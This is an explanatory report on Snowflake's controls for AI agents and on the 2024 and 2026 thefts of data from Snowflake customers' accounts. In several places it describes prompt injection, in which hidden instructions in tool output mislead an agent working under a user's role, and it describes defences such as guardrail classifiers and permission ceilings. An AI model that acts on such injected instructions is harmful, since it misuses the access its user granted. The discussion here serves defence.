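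Ordinary access rules offer little protection when malicious text misleads an agent, because the agent still works under its user's role and the database treats its requests as authorised. The Identity Defined Security Alliance argues that companies cannot remove every source of malicious text and should instead limit what a misled agent can reach. It recommends giving each agent a purpose-built role and withdrawing that role when the project ends.

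### Horizon and the 2026 controls

Snowflake's response builds on Horizon, its set of catalogue and governance features. A Snowflake tutorial shows staff using Horizon to find and label personal data, apply row rules and masks, trace which columns feed which reports, check data quality and see who has read which data. These functions are useful for people as well as agents. In 2026 Snowflake added controls specifically for agents.

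Some Snowflake features let a company tell agents and people apart. Since July, an agent can have its own type of user account, with its own permissions (Snowflake, *SERVICE_AGENT user type (General availability)*, 2026). Many agents work on behalf of a person instead, and for these, administrators can write data rules that apply only while an agent is active (Snowflake, 2026). For example, a payroll analyst could read individual salaries herself while her agent gets masked ones.

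In August Snowflake added a column to its access log that lists the agents involved each time one reads data for a user. The column gives the name of a full Cortex agent, but for an agent built outside Snowflake it gives only the type, according to Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026). An investigator could therefore learn that an outside agent had read a salary table but would need another source to identify the agent.

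The most direct way to address broad roles is a ceiling on what an agent may do, which became generally available in September. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), an agent can do only what both the user's role and the ceiling allow. If the analyst's role lets her read and change salaries but the ceiling allows only reading, her agent can only read them. Since November, administrators have also been able to grant roles that expire automatically, which reduces the number of forgotten permissions an agent might inherit.

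Cortex AI Guardrails are designed to block prompt injection. They became generally available for the coding agent in April, according to Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails (General availability)* (2026), and were extended to CoWork and customers' own agents in May (Snowflake, 2026). A specialised model checks the output of an agent's tools for malicious instructions before the text reaches the main model. This is available to customers on the Enterprise edition or above, in addition to a basic check that is always on (Snowflake, 2026). Snowflake's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks the specialised model catches or how often it blocks harmless text. A setting added in November lets customers gather some evidence themselves by recording suspected attacks without blocking them.

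If an agent is misled anyway, limits on moving data can reduce the damage. MacAndrew (June 2026) reported in *Snowflake unveils platform upgrades for CoCo, CoWork* that administrators would be able to define where data may go and have Snowflake block forbidden transfers instead of flagging them afterwards. By late July these policies were generally available, and a broader package for detecting suspicious transfers was in preview. A rule requiring at least two people to approve destructive system changes was also generally available.

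Snowflake launched Cortex AI Gateway, its central control point for agents, in private preview in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake debuts Cortex AI Gateway to govern and monitor enterprise AI agents* (2026). The gateway also covers agents made by other companies, such as Claude Code, and uses technology from Natoma to check who asked for an action and whether that person may take it. Dotson reported that Snowflake expanded it in November with features such as detecting agent abuse. Snowflake says the parts that connect agents to models, record each request and track costs became generally available on 3 November. That release did not include the control over tools, which matters most when an agent can issue a refund or send an email.

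These controls answer much of the objection about broad roles, provided that customers set them up. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, an agent without a ceiling keeps its user's full permissions. A company that never had time to narrow its roles will still need time to choose ceilings, though Snowflake supplies some ready-made ones.

They do much less about appropriate use. A ceiling limits operations, but the bonus proposal involves only reading two tables and writing a report, which are all permitted. A ceiling also cannot distinguish a report that the finance director requested from one prompted by a hidden instruction. Ramaswamy accepted in his March post about a control plane that some of these decisions need a person. Outside testing may expose more weaknesses before customers encounter them. In September, Snowflake (2026) announced that PromptArmor would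 test selected features before their release and report its findings privately.

### Data in open formats

All these rules are easiest to enforce when Snowflake runs the query, but Ramaswamy expects much company data to be stored elsewhere. In 2024 he told Sequoia Capital that customers saw 100 or 1,000 times more data in general cloud storage than in a specialised system like Snowflake. He predicted that within ten years most data would be in general cloud storage, in formats that many companies' software can read. Snowflake has promoted one such format, Apache Iceberg, which stores a table as ordinary files with a description of how they fit together.

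Letting outside programs read Iceberg files directly creates a problem for access rules. Ramaswamy told Investment Reports that Snowflake's policy engine works alongside its query planner, the software that decides how to run a query. An outside program uses its own planner and gets every row and column in each file it reads, so it would have to apply the row rules and masks itself.

Sharing data between two Snowflake customers avoids this, because Snowflake still runs the query. The engineer Kawabata (2026) tested sharing in August between two accounts in the same organisation and found that the provider's masks and row rules still applied to the recipient.

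Snowflake has been opening its tables to outside software through Horizon's catalogue, starting with a preview it listed in November 2025. In October 2026 it made generally available a log of the requests that outside query engines send to the catalogue. The log can help a company discover that an outside program requested the salary table, but it does not mask the salaries. In its announcement of the log, Snowflake does not promise that row rules and masks will apply to the outside program.

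Databricks also has row filters and masks, but customers define them in Databricks' own catalogue, according to its *When to use ABAC vs table-level row filters and column masks*. A company that reads the same files with both Snowflake and Databricks may have to write each rule twice and keep the two versions consistent. Ramaswamy warned about this duplication, which can occur even when nobody copies the data.

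Keeping everything in Snowflake would avoid the duplication but increase dependence on one supplier. Forrester advises buyers to reduce that dependence by preferring platforms with open table formats and metadata that other systems can use. Snowflake's head of product, Christian Kleinerman, told MacAndrew that putting all of a company's data on one vendor's platform is "a tale of the past". A company that uses several vendors should ask every program that can read the files the sales manager's salary question, and check that the salaries stay hidden.

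## The 2024 thefts from Snowflake customers' accounts

In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to sign in to the accounts of Snowflake's customers and copied records about at least 100 million people. Roles, row rules and masks protect data only if the person signing in is the account's owner. The thefts involved no AI system, so they test Ramaswamy's claim about security, not his claim about accuracy.

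### From April to July 2024

The journalist Krebs (2024), in *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions*, traced the thefts to the end of 2023. Hackers had learned that many large companies kept sensitive customer data in Snowflake accounts protected by little more than a username and password. They searched criminal markets for stolen Snowflake passwords and began signing in. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that helped Snowflake investigate, dated the first activity to 14 April 2024, according to TechTarget. Prosecutors later said the conspiracy began in February.

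On 28 May, a group called ShinyHunters offered to sell data on 560 million Ticketmaster users, according to a letter from two US senators (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2024). Snowflake disclosed the hacking campaign two days later (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The bank Santander and the car-parts retailer Advance Auto Parts also announced thefts of customer or employee information. In June, the department store chain Neiman Marcus began telling its customers about a breach. The *Gianne v Neiman Marcus complaint* (2024) says the thieves accessed information including names, addresses, dates of birth, partial credit card numbers and the last four digits of Social Security numbers.

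AT&T disclosed its breach on 12 July. Thieves had taken six months of call and text records covering about 110 million people, nearly all of its customers. The records showed which numbers had contacted each other and when, but not what anyone said. FBI leaders warned that they could still expose contacts between agents and secret sources, according to Fortune's *Unlikely trio linked to hack of AT&T data attempt to sell it* (2025). AT&T reportedly paid a hacker $370,000 to delete the records, but payment did not guarantee deletion. One of the thieves later admitted demanding money again from a company he had already extorted.

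The 560 million figure for Ticketmaster came from the thieves' advertisement for the stolen data. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) nevertheless gives it as the number of customer records stolen. The court handling the resulting lawsuits writes only that the thieves "allegedly" took the personal information of over 500 million people across all the victims. The lower figure of at least 100 million comes from the U.S. Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, published in August 2026. It is a minimum, so the true total could be much higher.

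Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024) shows that Mandiant's figure of about 165 counted organisations warned that their data might have been exposed. In June 2024 it was not a count of confirmed thefts, although many reports soon used it as one. The Justice Department has since said that the thieves compromised data belonging to at least 165 customers.

### Old passwords and no second check

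The thieves got most of the passwords from infostealers, malicious programs that copy the passwords saved on a computer and send them to a criminal, who can sell them in bulk. Some of this malware came bundled with pirated software. According to SecurityWeek, some of the infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities. A thief could therefore get the password to a customer's database from a contractor's home computer, even if the customer's own office network had no malware.

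Some of the passwords had been stolen as early as 2020. Mandiant and Snowflake found that the login details for at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had already been exposed. Mandiant said the thefts worked because the customers had not changed the passwords, turned on multi-factor authentication or set up network allow lists. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and an allow list blocks logins from anywhere except approved locations, such as the company's offices. Any one of these precautions would usually have stopped thieves from logging in with a password stolen in 2020.

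A thief who signed in with an employee's password had the same access as the employee, so a payroll analyst's password let the thief read every salary the analyst could. Roles with narrow permissions reduce the potential loss, but following Ramaswamy's advice to keep data together in one governed place increases it, because one password may give access to records that a company once kept in a dozen separate systems.

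Mandiant found no evidence that the thieves got in through a breach of Snowflake's corporate systems, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Snowflake customers may have been hit by breach*. The security company CrowdStrike supported Snowflake's statement that no flaw in its software caused the thefts. Both companies were working with Snowflake, so their findings alone might not be conclusive, but US prosecutors also attribute the thefts to stolen login details.

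Some later summaries wrongly describe the thefts as a hack of Snowflake itself. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) attributes them to criminals who "hacked into Snowflake's systems", which suggests a software flaw. Even the Justice Department's headline refers to the culprit hacking the provider, though the text below it describes stolen logins to customers' accounts.

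### The dispute over responsibility

Ramaswamy first responded at length on 6 June 2024, the last day of Snowflake's annual conference. "It's clear that we have to do something about this," he said in Runtime's *Default MFA is coming soon to Snowflake*. Snowflake had spent the week urging customers to turn on multi-factor authentication, and he called requiring it the next logical step. He warned that Snowflake could not simply switch the requirement on, because many customers have automated programs that sign in to Snowflake and cannot read a code from a phone.

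Other suppliers were already moving to require multi-factor authentication. The Stack noted that GitHub, a service where programmers store code, had made it compulsory that January and that Microsoft would start requiring it for its Azure cloud in July. Snowflake was therefore only months behind them when the thefts became public.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Ramaswamy on 16 July, four days after AT&T's announcement. They called the Ticketmaster and AT&T thefts easily preventable and asked why Snowflake had not enforced multi-factor authentication or detected the thieves in time. They also blamed the customers, writing that the old passwords and missing protections on the accounts "seemingly reflect gross negligence".

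Ramaswamy gave his fullest answer in 2025, when he told Masters of Scale that security is "a shared issue" and that Snowflake had offered multi-factor authentication for over a decade, along with network policies that restrict who can connect. He declined to say which customers were at fault, calling that "simply not helpful".

Snowflake was right that customers could have used multi-factor authentication, and an administrator could have set a network policy for the whole company. But critics pointed out that administrators had no simple way to require multi-factor authentication of every user, because employees had to enrol themselves. In July 2024 Snowflake gave administrators a control that makes it compulsory across an account, which supports the critics' point.

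Requiring multi-factor authentication protects a company much better than offering it when a thief needs only one weak account. Even if a company with 500 users persuades 98% of them to enrol voluntarily, ten accounts still open with a password alone. Those ten may well include a former contractor's forgotten account, whose owner will never see the reminder to enrol.

Ramaswamy also described what Snowflake had changed. It now detects logins from unexpected places, then warns the customer or shuts off the account. It watches criminal markets for customers' passwords and disables any it finds, and it has direct contacts with its customers' security staff. Snowflake can do some of this better than any single customer can, because it sees logins across all of them. The login details for most of the accounts used in 2024 had already been exposed, so the same monitoring might have found many of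 them before the thieves did. "Shared responsibility" fairly describes the arrangement, but Snowflake was not yet doing its full share in 2024.

### Making multi-factor authentication compulsory

Snowflake made multi-factor authentication the default for password logins in customer accounts created from October 2024. It then promised that by November 2025 it would block all logins that use only a password.

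It missed that date. In May 2025 Snowflake (2025) began requiring a second proof of identity from people who sign in with a password to Snowsight, its own web interface. It exempted other routes, such as the reporting tool Power BI, and said the exemption would end by March 2026. In October 2025 it revised the plan again, and Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out three stages:

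| Period | Who has to comply |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone who signs in to Snowsight with a password |
| May to July 2026 | New users, whichever tool they use |
| August to October 2026 | All users, including automated programs |

The exemption for other tools mattered because someone who had enrolled for Snowsight could still connect through a reporting tool with only a password, and so could anyone who had stolen that password.

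Automated programs have to stop using passwords altogether. One replacement is workload identity federation, in which the cloud platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity, so there is no stored password to steal. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* describes a tool that helps administrators prepare for the final stage, since large accounts often have people and programs signing in by different methods.

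Snowflake attributed its last delay of the rule, from August to October 2026, to customers who found the earlier timetable too complex. So even after the thefts, some of the businesses it would protect wanted more time. That makes Snowflake's reluctance to impose the rule before 2024 easier to understand, but it also shows why leaving the choice to customers worked badly.

In September 2026, the final stage of Snowflake's plan to make multi-factor authentication compulsory still had a month to run. It is unclear whether the last customers switched by the end of October. The plan also exempts trial accounts and reader accounts, which customers create to share data with outsiders who have no Snowflake account. Krebs (2026) therefore slightly overstated the change in a September article, *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions*, which said that Snowflake had made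 multi-factor authentication compulsory on all accounts.

### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Canadian police arrested Connor Moucka, of Kitchener, Ontario, in October 2024, and Canada extradited him to the United States in July 2025. He pleaded guilty on 5 August 2026 to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and a related conspiracy. According to the Justice Department, the conspirators collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the companies they stole from lost more than $9.5 million, not counting losses to those companies' customers. The court set his sentencing for 27 October.

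Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier stationed in South Korea at the time of the thefts, received 70 months in prison in September 2026 for hacking and extorting telecommunications companies. The judge also ordered him to pay $294,978 to victims. Prosecutors have charged a third man, John Binns, an American who was in a Turkish prison in February 2025.

Customers and employees whose data the thieves took have sued both Snowflake and the companies that used it. Several of those companies have settled. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). AT&T agreed to a $177 million settlement, but Mealey's' *2 AT&T Data Breach MDLs Preliminarily Settle For Total Of $177 Million* (2025) notes that it covers two separate incidents, so not all of the money is for the Snowflake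 thefts.

Snowflake itself is still contesting lawsuits over the thefts. In October 2025 a federal judge in Montana refused to dismiss claims against it by consumers and financial institutions. The ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether Snowflake was negligent. By March 2026 the two sides were exchanging evidence, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in Snowflake's annual filing. Other courts were still sending cases to Montana in August 2026, as the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *In re Snowflake, Inc., Data Security Breach Litigation* (2026) shows.

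According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, the plaintiffs commonly allege that the "shared responsibility" model makes Snowflake jointly responsible with its customers for protecting the data. Ramaswamy uses the same idea to explain why customers had duties of their own.

Shareholders have sued separately. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed in May, alleges that Snowflake's leaders concealed how poorly customers' data was protected. No court has yet tested these allegations.

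### Later thefts through connected services

Ramaswamy said in 2025 that he hoped such incidents were "a thing of the past". In April 2026 thieves again took data from Snowflake customers, this time without a password. They broke into Anodot, a company whose monitoring software connects to its customers' data, and stole authentication tokens, which are strings of characters that a connected service presents to prove that a customer has already given it access. Anyone who holds a working token can use it, and Snowflake can't ask for a second proof of identity because no person is logging in.

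Anodot reported that its Snowflake connection was failing on 4 April, and within days reports emerged that the thieves had used its tokens against more than a dozen companies. According to Cardiet's *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (2026), ShinyHunters then threatened the video game developer Rockstar Games and leaked some of its data after a deadline passed. Snowflake gave much the same response as in 2024, telling reporters that the incident had affected a small number of its customers and involved no flaw or breach in its own systems (RH-ISAC, *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*).

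A warning had come eight months earlier, in August 2025, when thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat tool, to copy data from customers of the software supplier Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves then searched the stolen data for more access tokens, including ones for Snowflake.

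Compulsory multi-factor authentication would not have stopped the Anodot thefts, and AI agents make this gap more important. An outside agent using a company's Snowflake data also needs a token or key, and a thief who copies it can read whatever the agent can read. Narrow permissions, short-lived tokens and a network allow list would limit the damage, but customers still decide whether to use many of these settings, as they did with multi-factor authentication in 2024.
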